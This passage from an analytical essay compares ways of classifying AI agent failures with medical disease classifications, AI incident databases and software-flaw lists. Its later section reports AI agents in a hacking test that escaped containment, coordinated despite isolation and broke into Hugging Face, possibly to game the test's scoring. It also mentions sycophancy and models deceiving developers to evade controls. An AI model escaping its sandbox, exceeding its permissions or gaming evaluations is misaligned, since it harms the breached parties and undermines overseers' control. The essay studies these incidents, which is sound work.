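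Others have had to change the categories. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts MAST to single agents that operate a computer. It keeps "premature termination" unchanged but divides "step repetition" in two, depending on whether the agent fails to make a new plan or ignores what the computer shows it. It also merges several categories of communication breakdown into one, which covers an agent losing track of information between steps.

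*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and keep some information private. Three of MAST's modes, including loss of conversation history, do not arise there because each agent has its own record of events. Two of the paper's modes correspond to one in MAST, "no or incomplete verification". In some cases the same act serves one person faithfully and fails another, so the standard for failure affects the categories as well as the number of failures counted.

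In the largest comparison, *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) derived 65 types of failure from research papers and from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Every MAST mode matched at least one of their types, but 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no match in MAST. Much of this is a difference in scope, since their list includes faults in outside services that agents rely on, which MAST was never meant to cover.

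Deciding whether two taxonomies match takes judgement. Li and colleagues checked 50 of the GitHub failures in two ways. They found that 33 had no place in MAST when they went by failure type, and 39 when they inspected each failure. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50, a kappa of only about 0.32. Percentages for how much of one taxonomy another covers are therefore less precise than they look.

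Cemri and colleagues have since moved away from a fixed list. They used their program to build separate taxonomies for six domains, and any two had an average overlap of 0.14, about the same as two lists of 16 categories that share four. Some of this difference is by design, because the program looks for failures specific to each domain and each agent's role. MAST still helped on one set of programming tasks, where an agent solved 60% with ordinary written feedback, 68% with feedback based on MAST and 70% with feedback based on a taxonomy made for that agent.

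The failure modes that concern checking seem to have carried over best to other systems, perhaps because any system that produces an answer can fail to check it. Modes that depend on how agents share a conversation disappear when engineers design the conversation differently.

### The argument from convergence

A realist might look for agreement between whole taxonomies instead of between judges. If teams working independently listed the same failure modes, the agreement would be hard to attribute to chance or to one team's habits.

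*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) collects more than 60 named categories of AI agent failure from 27 papers and merges them into six clusters: errors in using tools, failures of planning, decline over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, safety and security failures, and problems with measurement. Several of the papers had arrived at overlapping distinctions with different annotators. Albayaydh and colleagues consider this better evidence for their taxonomy than agreement within a single team.

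That would be right if the overlap were independent of the people who found it, but Albayaydh and colleagues did the merging themselves and adjusted the clusters until each one matched a distinct stage in an agent's work. Some of the merges are questionable. For example, they combined invented function names with wrong numbers of function calls, on the grounds that both are failures to identify the right tool. But an agent that calls the right function once too often has identified the right tool. ToolScan, one of their sources, has separate categories for repeated calls and for too few calls, and either would be a closer match for wrong numbers of calls.

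The match with MAST is weaker still. Albayaydh and colleagues say that its three groups correspond closely to two of their clusters, coordination and measurement. But MAST's verification failures occur when agents don't check their own work properly, whereas the measurement cluster covers researchers' unsound tests, such as those whose answers have leaked into a model's training data. These failures have different remedies. MAST was also one of the 27 papers, so some resemblance to the final taxonomy is unsurprising.

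The papers were not independent of one another either, because many of them tested similar agents, which reason in words, call a tool, read the result and continue. A tool call consists of a function name and arguments, each with a name, type and value, and ToolScan lists errors in each of these parts. Any two teams that studied such calls would probably produce similar lists.

A realist can accept this explanation, because the parts of a tool call are real and a program that checks argument types will catch type errors from any model. But programmers created those divisions when they designed the interface, so the convergence doesn't show that wrong names and wrong values come from different processes inside the model.

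Albayaydh and colleagues acknowledge that another team might have drawn the boundaries somewhat differently. This would be easy to test by giving several teams the original categories, with examples but without the names of the papers, and having each team group them separately. If most of them produced the same six clusters, the argument would be much stronger.

A better test would have judges classify the same failures with different taxonomies. Cemri and colleagues did something close to this with TRAIL, a set of agent traces whose errors experts had labelled. Language-model judges agreed with the experts on the general area of failure with a kappa of 0.682 when they used categories the program had derived from traces, and 0.516 when they used TRAIL's own handwritten categories. Judges using different categories could therefore recover many of the same broad groups, which is some evidence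 that these groups do not depend entirely on wording. But the comparison covered only general areas, and most disputes about failure modes concern the finer divisions within them.

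## How medical classifications decide where to stop dividing

Doctors argued about how finely to divide diseases long before anyone classified AI failures. They had to count deaths before they knew what caused most of them, so they built usable lists without first settling how many diseases there are. The most widely used list, the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), is now in its eleventh revision, and the network of diseases behind it has no final level of subdivision.

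### Farr's argument for several classifications

William Farr was the first medical statistician of the General Register Office of England and Wales, which opened in 1837. According to the World Health Organization's *History of the development of the ICD*, he complained that doctors had three or four names for the same disease and used each name for as many different diseases. He wanted a uniform list, which he thought mattered as much to his work as weights and measures did to physics.

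But Farr accepted more than one way to classify diseases. *The International Classification of Diseases*, Israel's short history from 1978, reprints an 1856 passage in which Farr calls classification a method of generalization and concludes that "several classifications may, therefore, be used with advantage". A medical practitioner might divide diseases by whether they need surgery or medicine, an anatomist by the organ affected, and a lawyer by whether death was sudden or slow.

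Farr used violent deaths as an example in a passage reproduced in the US CDC's *Relevant Quotes from William Farr*. People die in battle, by murder, by execution, by suicide, in surgery and by accident. These could be the main headings, with poison, suffocation and other means below them, but a toxicologist might reverse the order. Suppose a register contains 30 suicides by poison, 20 suicides by hanging and 10 murders by poison. Both schemes would summarize it correctly, the first as 50 suicides and 10 murders and the second as 40 poisonings and 20 suffocations.

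This is close to the moderate purpose view, since Farr did not think every grouping was useful. He wanted to group diseases that have a real affinity or that doctors are likely to confuse. The second reason is purely practical, because a heading that covers both typhus and typhoid will have the right total even if doctors often mistake one for the other.

In 1853 an international congress of statisticians asked Farr and Marc d'Espine, a doctor from Geneva, to prepare a common list of causes of death. They produced two lists, which Lewes (1988), in *Dr Marc d'Espine's Statistical Nosology*, describes as the contenders for an international standard. Farr's had five groups, one of which arranged diseases by the part of the body affected. D'Espine's grouped diseases by their nature, with headings such as "gouty" and "herpetic". The congress adopted a compromise list of about 139 headings, and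 later revisions followed Farr's model.

The number of headings depended on who needed the list. In 1893 Jacques Bertillon, head of the Paris statistical office, presented a classification in three lengths, and later conferences also approved more than one length.

| Year | Short list | Intermediate list | Detailed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 44 | 99 | 161 |
| 1900 | 35 | – | 179 |
| 1938 | 44 | 87 | 200 |

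One city might have published 44 causes of death and another 161, even if both had exactly the same diseases. Statistics of illness needed more headings than statistics of death because many common diseases rarely kill anyone. A 1936 Canadian code for illness had about 380 headings.

None of these lists was meant to name every condition. Israel distinguishes a statistical classification from a nomenclature, which gives a separate name to every condition that doctors can specifically describe. He says this complete specificity makes a nomenclature unsuitable for statistics. A health ministry would learn very little from a table with 50,000 rows, most of them showing one death or none.

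### Cutting a list from a network

ICD-11, which the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2019, combines the two. Chute and Çelik (2022), in *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure*, explain that it is built on the Foundation, a network of entries for diseases, syndromes and other health conditions. They put the number of entries at about 70,000, while Harrison, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *ICD-11*, put it at about 80,000. Each entry has a name, a permanent identifier, and links to broader entries (its parents) and narrower ones (its children).

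An entry in the Foundation can have several parents. Stomach cancer, for example, is listed under both cancers and diseases of the digestive system. There is also no limit on the number of levels below an entry, and Chute and Çelik write that the Foundation "can and does descend to an arbitrary depth".

Statisticians can't count patients with the Foundation alone, because adding up its branches would count each case of stomach cancer twice. A regulator using Microsoft's 2026 taxonomy might count a malicious plugin twice in the same way. Statisticians need a list in which every case has exactly one place. ICD-11's developers make such a list, called a linearization, by choosing which entries to include, deciding how deep to go, and giving each entry a single parent.

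The choice of parent category can change disease statistics. A stroke begins in the blood vessels and damages the brain. ICD-10 put strokes in the chapter on the circulatory system, and the main ICD-11 list puts them in the chapter on the nervous system. Deaths from circulatory disease will appear to fall when a country changes lists, even if nobody's health has improved. Beesetty's figures for Compositional Collapse changed for a similar reason, when the program checked for a different category first. ICD-11 also lists stroke under its other parent, the circulatory chapter, with a note that its main place is elsewhere, so anyone who wants the old total can work it out.

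The list must also have a place for every case, so software adds residual categories at every level, except where they have been ruled out as senseless. "Other specified" is for a condition that the doctor has named but that isn't listed separately, and "unspecified" is for one that the doctor hasn't described in enough detail.

Residual categories such as "other specified" have no entries in the Foundation, because their meaning depends on which diseases the rest of the list names. "Other specified" covers more diseases in a list that names ten than in one that names twenty. A doctor therefore can't assume that what is true of one patient in a residual category is true of another.

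People can make several lists from the same network. The main list is for statistics on death and illness, and others are for primary care and dermatology. A dermatologist can use a list that divides skin disease finely and heart disease coarsely, and a cardiologist could use one that does the opposite. Harrison and colleagues say that translation between such lists is reliable because the lists all refer to the same entries. AI researchers have no such shared network. When Li and colleagues tried to match their types of failure to MAST, two ways of checking the match agreed only weakly.

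### Below the shoreline

Codes in the main ICD-11 list have a limited number of characters, so they can't express every level of the Foundation. Chute and Çelik compare the Foundation to a deep sea and the list to the land, and describe entries too specific for the list as "below the shoreline". These entries keep their identifiers but have no codes of their own.

Chronic primary pain is pain that lasts or recurs for more than three months and that no other condition explains better. The Foundation has separate entries for chronic primary low back pain and chronic primary cervical (neck) pain. In the main list both have the code MG30.02, for chronic primary musculoskeletal pain, so a table of national statistics will combine them. But if a hospital's software also stores the Foundation identifiers, a researcher who later suspects that neck pain and back pain need different treatment can separate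 the two without rereading every patient's notes.

So neck pain and back pain are one category or two depending on whether we look at the Foundation or the list. The shoreline also doesn't show where the real boundaries are, since two entries with the same code could have quite different causes, and stages of one process could have different codes.

### Adding codes and combining them

According to Chute and Çelik, someone who wants a more detailed list can either add narrower categories or leave the detail to combinations of codes.

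The United States took the first option. In October 2015, American hospitals and doctors moved from ICD-9-CM, with about 14,000 diagnosis codes, to ICD-10-CM, with about 70,000. Harrison and colleagues say that many users found WHO's version of ICD-10 too coarse for clinical work and billing, so several countries made more detailed versions of their own. These versions differ too much for adequate international comparisons.

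Much of the increase came from multiplying one distinction by another. In a torus fracture, a child's bone buckles without breaking through. When this happens at the wrist end of the radius, a bone in the forearm, ICD-10-CM codes the fracture by side (right, left or unspecified) and by stage of care (first treatment, normal healing, slow healing, failure to join, joining in the wrong position, or later effects). Three options for side and six for stage make 18 codes for one type of fracture. These codes describe real differences between patients, but they were not added because anyone had discovered 18 kinds of torus fracture.

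More codes don't necessarily produce more accurate records either. In 2008 Hude Quan and colleagues reported on 4,008 hospital charts from Alberta that had been coded in both ICD-9-CM and ICD-10. They checked the codes for 32 conditions against a fresh reading of the charts. Among patients who had a condition, the share whose codes recorded it ranged from 9% to 83% with ICD-9-CM and from 13% to 81% with ICD-10, depending on the condition. They concluded that the newer system had not significantly improved the data. But Canada's version of ICD-10 is much smaller than the American one, so the study can't show whether the extra American detail helped or hurt.

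ICD-11 mostly avoids creating a separate code for every combination of disease and detail. Coders instead attach extension codes to the code for a disease to record details such as its severity, cause, timing or place in the body. ICD-11 has more than 20,000 of these extension codes. If 100 types of fracture each had three options for side and six for stage, separate codes for every combination would require 100 × 3 × 6 = 1,800 codes, while extension codes would reduce the total to 100 + 3 + 6 = 109.

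Combining codes can also keep different kinds of information separate. Harrison and colleagues describe a patient who vomits badly after an operation. One group of codes records the disease that required surgery, and another can record the vomiting, the anaesthetic that caused it, and whether the dose was too high or the timing was wrong.

ICD-11 limits which details coders can combine with each disease. For a stomach cancer, for example, a coder can specify the part of the stomach but not a part of the leg. If a combination already has its own code, the software substitutes that code. Otherwise, two hospitals could record the same illness differently, and a search for either version would miss some patients.

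Coders may also leave the extensions out. Harrison and colleagues expect that payment systems may need rules about how much detail to record. A missing extension is a smaller problem than a wrong category, but it still leaves a gap in the statistics.

SNOMED CT, an international terminology for patients' records, goes further towards naming everything. It has more than 350,000 concepts, which can overlap, and each can belong to several broader ones. The concepts don't have to cover every case precisely, because a doctor who can't find a precise one can record a broader one. This suits a doctor's notes, where the aim is to describe one patient. To produce statistics, a hospital can then convert the records to ICD codes, which often group many concepts under one code. The hospital can therefore decide how finely to count after the doctor has recorded the detail, and can change that decision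 later.

### What residual categories hide

When a classification stops dividing, the remaining cases still need a category. Only a few hundred of the several thousand known rare diseases had their own codes in ICD-10. Doctors had to record many of the others under a residual or broader category, along with unrelated conditions. A health ministry that had only the codes could not count the patients with one of these diseases or tell whether they were dying young. The ICD-11 Foundation has entries with unique identifiers for more than 5,000 rare diseases, so hospitals that store the identifiers can now find these patients even when the disease has no code of its own in the statistical classification.

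Residual categories can also contain many common cases. DSM-IV, the 1994 predecessor of DSM-5, listed two specific eating disorders, anorexia nervosa and bulimia nervosa, and a residual diagnosis, "eating disorder not otherwise specified", which mainly indicated that a patient had neither. Christopher Fairburn and Kristin Bohn reported in 2005 that about 60% of outpatients with eating disorders had the residual diagnosis.

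Some of these patients had narrowly missed a specific diagnosis. Under DSM-IV, a woman who starved herself, feared gaining weight and was severely underweight did not have anorexia if she still menstruated. Someone who binged and vomited once a week did not have bulimia, which required twice a week. Others had a recognisable pattern that the handbook had not yet accepted as a full diagnosis, such as bingeing without vomiting or any other attempt to compensate.

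In 2013, DSM-5 dropped the menstruation requirement for anorexia, lowered the threshold for bulimia to once a week, and made binge eating disorder a separate diagnosis. It also replaced the residual diagnosis with two, "other specified" and "unspecified". A doctor who uses "other specified" gives the reason, such as atypical anorexia, in which a patient has lost a lot of weight and has the other features of anorexia but is not underweight.

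These changes shrink the residual category for different reasons. Recognising binge eating disorder could be a discovery, if people with it share a cause or respond to the same treatment. Moving the bulimia threshold is more like moving the threshold for hypertension, and supporters of HiTOP would expect it if eating disorders differ only in degree. Researchers can therefore infer from the size of a residual category that a list fits its patients badly, but not whether they should add a category or move a threshold.

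Leaving out a residual category can hide the cases that don't fit. ErrorAtlas has no "Other" category, so an unusual failure has to go under one of the named ones. The rates for those categories may then include failures that don't belong there, and nobody can tell how many.

### Rules for stopping

If there is no natural last level, people who write a classification need other reasons to stop dividing, such as how rarely a category would be used. Chute and Çelik say that only the most common or important entries appear above the shoreline. A category with two cases a year can't show a trend, because the difference between two cases and four may be luck. But a rare disease can keep its own code if it is important enough. Smallpox still has one, although nobody has caught it since 1978, because health officials would need to know about even a single case.

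Treatment also influences where medical classifications divide diseases. The WHO split ICD-10's chapter on the blood and the immune system in two because the diseases differed in their causes, symptoms and care. ICD-10 divided acute myocardial infarctions, or heart attacks, by the part of the heart muscle affected, while ICD-11 divides them by whether an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, shows a change called ST elevation. ST elevation usually means that an artery is completely blocked and that doctors should open it at once. Both divisions reflect real differences, but ST elevation is more useful to a doctor who has to act within minutes. Coders can still record the affected part with an extension code.

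A division is also of little use if the people who apply it can't agree on which cases fit. Before publishing DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association had pairs of clinicians interview the same patients separately, and Darrel Regier and colleagues reported the results in 2013. For a proposed diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression, agreement was about what chance would produce (a Cohen's kappa of about zero), and the association left the diagnosis out. Major depression stayed in with a kappa of only 0.28. Dropping it would have left millions of patients without a diagnosis and cut the link with decades of research, so low agreement counted for more against a new category than against an established one.

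That concern for continuity can prevent useful changes as well as bad ones. Harrison and colleagues say that the WHO changed categories in ICD-11 only where it had credible reasons. The code for all heart attacks keeps the name and scope it had in ICD-10, so countries can compare totals before and after the change. Analysts can also reproduce the 264 causes of death and illness in the Global Burden of Disease Study, a worldwide comparison of health. But they will be unable to track the trend in heart attacks that damage the full thickness of the heart wall unless coders always add the extension for the part affected. Statisticians can estimate the size of such a break in a trend by coding the same records under both versions, a method called bridge coding.

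These rules can conflict. For example, a rare subtype may merit separation because it needs a different drug, but coders may not be able to recognise it reliably. The WHO has divided the decision between two committees. One, made up of medical and scientific experts, judges whether a proposed entry is medically sound and where it belongs in the Foundation. The other considers whether it would work in the statistical list and how it would affect coding and existing data. A new subtype that satisfies only the first committee can have an identifier but no code.

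## How incident databases count and divide failures

AI failures have no obvious unit for counting. If a chatbot gives a thousand users the same dangerous advice, the people who keep an incident database must decide whether that is one incident or a thousand before they can classify it, and their decision affects how common the failure seems. Deaths are easier to count because it is clear what one death is, even when doctors dispute the cause.

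### Incidents, issues and variants

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020, collects public reports of harm involving AI. Within two years it held more than 2,000 reports of more than 300 incidents, since several news articles may describe one event. It also had a backlog of reports that described a danger but no event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a new scheme to include these.

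An *incident* is an alleged event in which an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did. An *issue* is an alleged harm that has not yet happened or been detected. A *variant* is a further incident that involves the same AI system and causes as one already in the database and produces similar harms. A variant's identifier consists of a prefix for the database that assigned it, the incident's number and the variant's own number, so "AIID:72.3" would be variant 3 of incident 72 in the AI Incident Database.

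McGregor and colleagues illustrate the scheme with facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. The database had received at least nine reports that Israeli security forces were using the system, but no known case of it misidentifying a Palestinian, so the editors had not accepted the reports as an incident. The whole deployment could be counted as one incident on the grounds that the system violates people's rights merely by existing. But one could object that the soldiers would cause much the same harm without it, and an incident has to be something that would not have happened without AI. Calling the reports an "issue" lets the editors keep them without settling this argument.

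Suppose somebody reported every misidentification. Each would be a separate event with its own victim, and the editors would soon have too many near-identical cases to write up. McGregor and colleagues would record the first as an incident and the rest as variants, because they all involve the same system, technical failings, harm and harmed population.

This definition is close to what a realist wants from a failure mode, since it groups events by shared cause and similar effects. But editors often know the effects and have to guess the cause. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) therefore tells editors to link two incidents only as "related" if the system is unknown in either case or the mechanisms differ substantially. It also allows a separate incident where grouping would hide different actors, places or historical significance.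 So two events with the same cause can still get separate numbers because readers will want to find them separately.

The same mechanism can also produce both incidents and non-incidents. Atherton and McGregor count near harm when a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. An invented court case becomes an incident when a lawyer files it with a court, but it is normally just a product error if the lawyer notices it in a private draft, even though the model has done the same thing. The database therefore measures only how often hallucinations had consequences that somebody made public, not how often models hallucinate.

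### Incidents without clear edges

By 2024 the database had more than 750 incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the cases that gave its editors the most trouble.

Some incidents have no clear beginning or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and hard to say when the harm stopped, since many children went into foster care. The database has one record for the whole scandal, but it could have had one for each family.

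Other failures repeat. The database has separate records for a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light and for one that allegedly braked suddenly in a tunnel and caused a pile-up. It also has a single record for a government investigation into more than a dozen fatal accidents. Reports of such accidents often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart. Counting each record as one failure would give the moon error the same weight as all the fatal accidents in the investigation.

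Harm can also be so diffuse that nobody can identify a victim. In one record, YouTube reportedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It isn't clear that any one viewer suffered harm, though society may have. The editors include such cases but find them the hardest to compare with others.

Atherton and McGregor have since added a rule for campaigns, such as a disinformation operation that produces hundreds of fake videos. Editors can give the campaign one record and add a separate record for a single video if it has a date, victim or consequence that people might look up. The same news article can support both records. This helps people searching the database, but totals will count that video twice, a problem that the main ICD-11 list avoids. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists whether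 repeats of a failure are one incident or many as an open question.

### Why two databases give such different totals

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a much larger database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives totals of 1,460 incidents for the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards for the OECD monitor. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024, since updated) gives July 2026 totals of over 1,500 for the AI Incident Database and over 16,600 for the OECD monitor. The OECD total presumably includes hazards.

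The definitions differ slightly, but how the databases are built matters more. People send reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which of them describe the same event. Only 123 named contributors made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The OECD monitor gets clusters of articles from a news platform, and language models sort these into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. It processes news in a four-day window, so an article that appears a week after the others may become a new incident. News about a lawsuit or an investigation often comes months later.

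Mengesha and colleagues show how much this can matter. They asked how often chatbots in the United States encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm in people seeking support from them.

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in those entries | 1 | 3 |
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
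| Individual cases in those records | 2 | 6 |
| Conversations, estimated from usage figures | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Most of the 77 entries were duplicates or "composite narratives", articles about a general problem that mention several cases. Even the 12 records included three safety tests and three composites. A language model estimated that those 12 records described between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, almost all of them in two of the composites.

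The last row counts something else, since a bad reply need not lead to an injury. It is also a rough estimate that applies OpenAI's figures for its own users to every other chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of conversations in which people sought such support tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to 33%. Someone who saw only the OECD entries might conclude that the failure had become almost ten times as common.

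These counts can all be correct because they measure different things. A journalist may want to know how many people died, while a company improving its model needs to know how many conversations went badly. The number of OECD entries, however, mostly measures how often newspapers reported on the subject again.

### Separate taxonomies for harms and causes

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, found that in September 2024 the AI Incident Database's basic record had no field for severity or cause. Its editors leave such questions to outside taxonomies, which they attach to the records. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the database has no official taxonomy because its founders assumed, in line with the moderate purpose view, that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

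The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, classifies harms. Its taxonomy separates tangible harm, which someone can observe, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. It also separates harm that has happened from harm that may happen. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, two annotators classify every incident independently. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not remove it, partly because people's different cultural experiences affect what they count as intangible harm.

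Another taxonomy, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), classifies causes. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) have annotators record what the system was for, such as translation, then how it worked, and then which technical faults, such as "distributional bias", led to the harm. News articles seldom explain the technology, so the annotators mark each label "known" or "potential".

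In the first 41 incidents, they found an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 technical causes per incident. That makes about 155 causes in total, and the percentages of incidents with each cause would add up to 378%. A scheme with one label per failure, like Beesetty's, would have to drop almost three out of four causes.

The labels are also weak evidence that the causes are real kinds. Of all the labels, 51% were only "potential". When annotators don't know what went wrong, the procedure is to look up earlier incidents in which a system had the same goal and methods, and consider the causes that people assigned to those. This is a sensible way to guess, but if annotators blame distributional bias for a bad translation because others blamed it for the last one, the database will show a recurring cause even if the two failures had different causes.

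The two taxonomies don't cover the same incidents. A fraudster who clones someone's voice causes harm that can be classified under CSET's taxonomy, but the software has worked as intended, so there is no technical failure to classify under GMF. By 2024 annotators had applied CSET's taxonomy to 214 (about 29%) of the roughly 750 incidents and GMF to 188 (about 25%). The database has since doubled in size and added taxonomies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of its taxonomies to every incident. A chart of "causes of AI incidents" drawn from these labels would cover only the minority of incidents that annotators had labeled.

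### Flaws that engineers can fix separately

The founders of the AI Incident Database took some of their ideas from computer security, where people count flaws separately from the attacks that exploit them. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has assigned ID numbers to publicly known software flaws. Bieringer and colleagues point out that one flaw can lead to many incidents and that one incident can involve several flaws.

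CVE gives flaws separate numbers if engineers can fix them independently. Heartbleed, a flaw made public in 2014, let outsiders read parts of a server's memory. It affected hundreds of thousands of websites but has one number, because they all used the same faulty code and one correction to that code removed the flaw.

A companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), classifies types of flaw at four main levels. Heartbleed's place in the list shows how the levels work.

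| Level | How specific it is | Heartbleed |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | A very general theme | Improper control of a resource through its lifetime |
| Class | Abstract, and usually independent of any language or technology | Operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer |
| Base | Specific enough to suggest how to detect or prevent the flaw | Out-of-bounds read |
| Variant | Tied to a particular language, technology or kind of product | Buffer over-read |

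A CWE variant is a narrow type of flaw, whereas a variant in the AI Incident Database is a single event. CWE's maintainers advise analysts to label flaws at the base or variant level, because a pillar or class is usually too vague to suggest a repair. The maintainers could divide a variant again, but they have little reason to if programmers would prevent both halves in the same way.

These rules are meant to guide repair, but the count isn't a matter of choice, because whether one correction removes two flaws is a fact about the code. A similar rule for AI could therefore satisfy both a realist and someone who thinks categories should be useful. In *FailureAtlas*, for example, two faults produce the same error code but need different repairs, so they would count as two. The five kinds of mistake that Arbuzov and colleagues say a Python tool can remove might count as one.

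Both of those examples concern software around a model, and the rule is harder to apply to the model itself. A programmer can usually correct one line without changing the rest of the program, but training changes many parameters at once, so fixing one failure can affect others. If every attempt to reduce sycophancy also changed how often a model refused requests, the two would count as one flaw under the rule, though few developers would want to count them that way.

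Repairs can also be too narrow. A developer could block one harmful question with a filter, block a reworded version with another, and continue indefinitely. Each wording would then be separately fixable and get its own number. Retraining might fix them all at once, in which case they would share one. A definite count therefore requires a rule about which repairs are allowed. This problem is rare in CVE because programmers mostly agree on what it means to correct the code.

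The rule may still partly work. Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise almost independently, so the two come close to being separately fixable. But researchers would again have to choose how large a side effect can be before two repairs count as one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, some of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, though they were supposed to work in isolation. About 700 of them joined the attack.

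The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* treats this attack as one incident, with 12 reports and no variants. That follows the rule for campaigns, under which a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective can be a single incident. The OECD monitor had at least eight entries about the attack by 6 September. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is dated 20 July, the day before OpenAI publicly said the agents were its own. Two more entries are dated 28 July. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) mentions four other platforms, while the OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) concentrates on one victim. Because these two share a date, the four-day window can't explain why they are separate, so the news platform probably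 treated them as different events from the start.

The OECD's monitor has divided this attack into several incidents, but its later entries also merge the attack with others. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) adds cases involving models from Meta and Anthropic, and its *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) adds the takeover of a programming website.

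One could also count 700 incidents, one for each agent that took part, much as researchers who test coding agents count every run that cheats. With 1,200 agents in total, that gives a failure rate of about 58%. But we can use this rate to predict what the next agent will do only if the runs are independent, and these agents were sharing information. If one agent found a way out and told the others, the 700 cases may provide little more evidence of a recurring failure mode than a single case would. The evidence would be much stronger if each agent had broken out by itself, and the editors would have had a better reason to list the cases as variants. So whether this was one failure or hundreds depends partly on what the agents did, not only on the editors' rules.

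The category is just as hard to settle. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) describes the models as acting "to cheat on a cybersecurity test", which would make this reward hacking. METR thought the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Most people would still call it reward hacking if the agents wanted to understand the scoring in order to exploit it, but if they wanted to find out what the task required, the failure would lie in the means they used. The AI Incident Database records that the models allegedly got access to test solutions, which fits either motive.

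The right fix depends on the agents' motive. If they wanted to steal the answers, developers could protect the answers better, but this might do little to stop agents that wanted to know how their work would be scored. Telling those agents more about the scoring might help, though it could also make cheating easier. The 700 agents may also have had different motives, so a single label for the attack could cover more than one failure mode.

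A taxonomy based on harm avoids this problem. Whatever their goal was, the agents got into systems without permission, so this is a security failure under Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy. The result is stranger under Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy, where a break-in by hundreds of agents would count as an unintended failure because nobody attacked the AI system. It would be in the same half of the list as a model that misreads a picture because of fog.

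### Categories that create legal duties

Unlike researchers, who can switch to another category if they dislike one, companies are bound by the categories in law. Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicts between legal definitions cause real difficulty because these definitions determine what companies must do.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" involving high-risk AI systems. The category covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Companies have two days to report infrastructure disruptions, ten to report a death and 15 to report the rest. If an AI system shuts down part of a power grid, its provider may have two days to report the failure, 15 days, or no duty to report it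 at all, depending on whether the disruption counts as "irreversible". Near misses don't count as serious incidents, although the AI Incident Database would include them.

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, uses a different boundary. It counts the theft of a model, or loss of control over one, as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is injured. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

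Whether a developer must report an incident like the attack on Hugging Face can depend on such wording. None of the database entries mentions a death or an injury, so the clause on loss of control does not seem to apply. The clause on deception might apply, depending on whether the agents deceived OpenAI, how much they increased the risk of a catastrophe, and whether a test of hacking skill counts as a test designed to elicit deception. Researchers can leave the attack in several categories while they investigate, but a developer facing such an incident has 15 days to decide whether the law requires a report.

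## Whether the list of failure modes ever becomes complete

A list of reportable incidents or a developer's list of things to test works best if few new kinds of failure are still to come. If AI failures belong to a limited number of natural kinds, people should find new kinds less and less often as they examine more failures. Researchers can check this with a *discovery curve*, which plots the number of categories found so far against the number of failures examined.

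A curve that levels off shows only that a list made by a particular rule is nearly finished, not that its categories are natural kinds. Someone who sorted failures by the day of the week would soon have seven categories and would never find an eighth. A curve that keeps rising would not refute the realist either, since there could be thousands of real kinds.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

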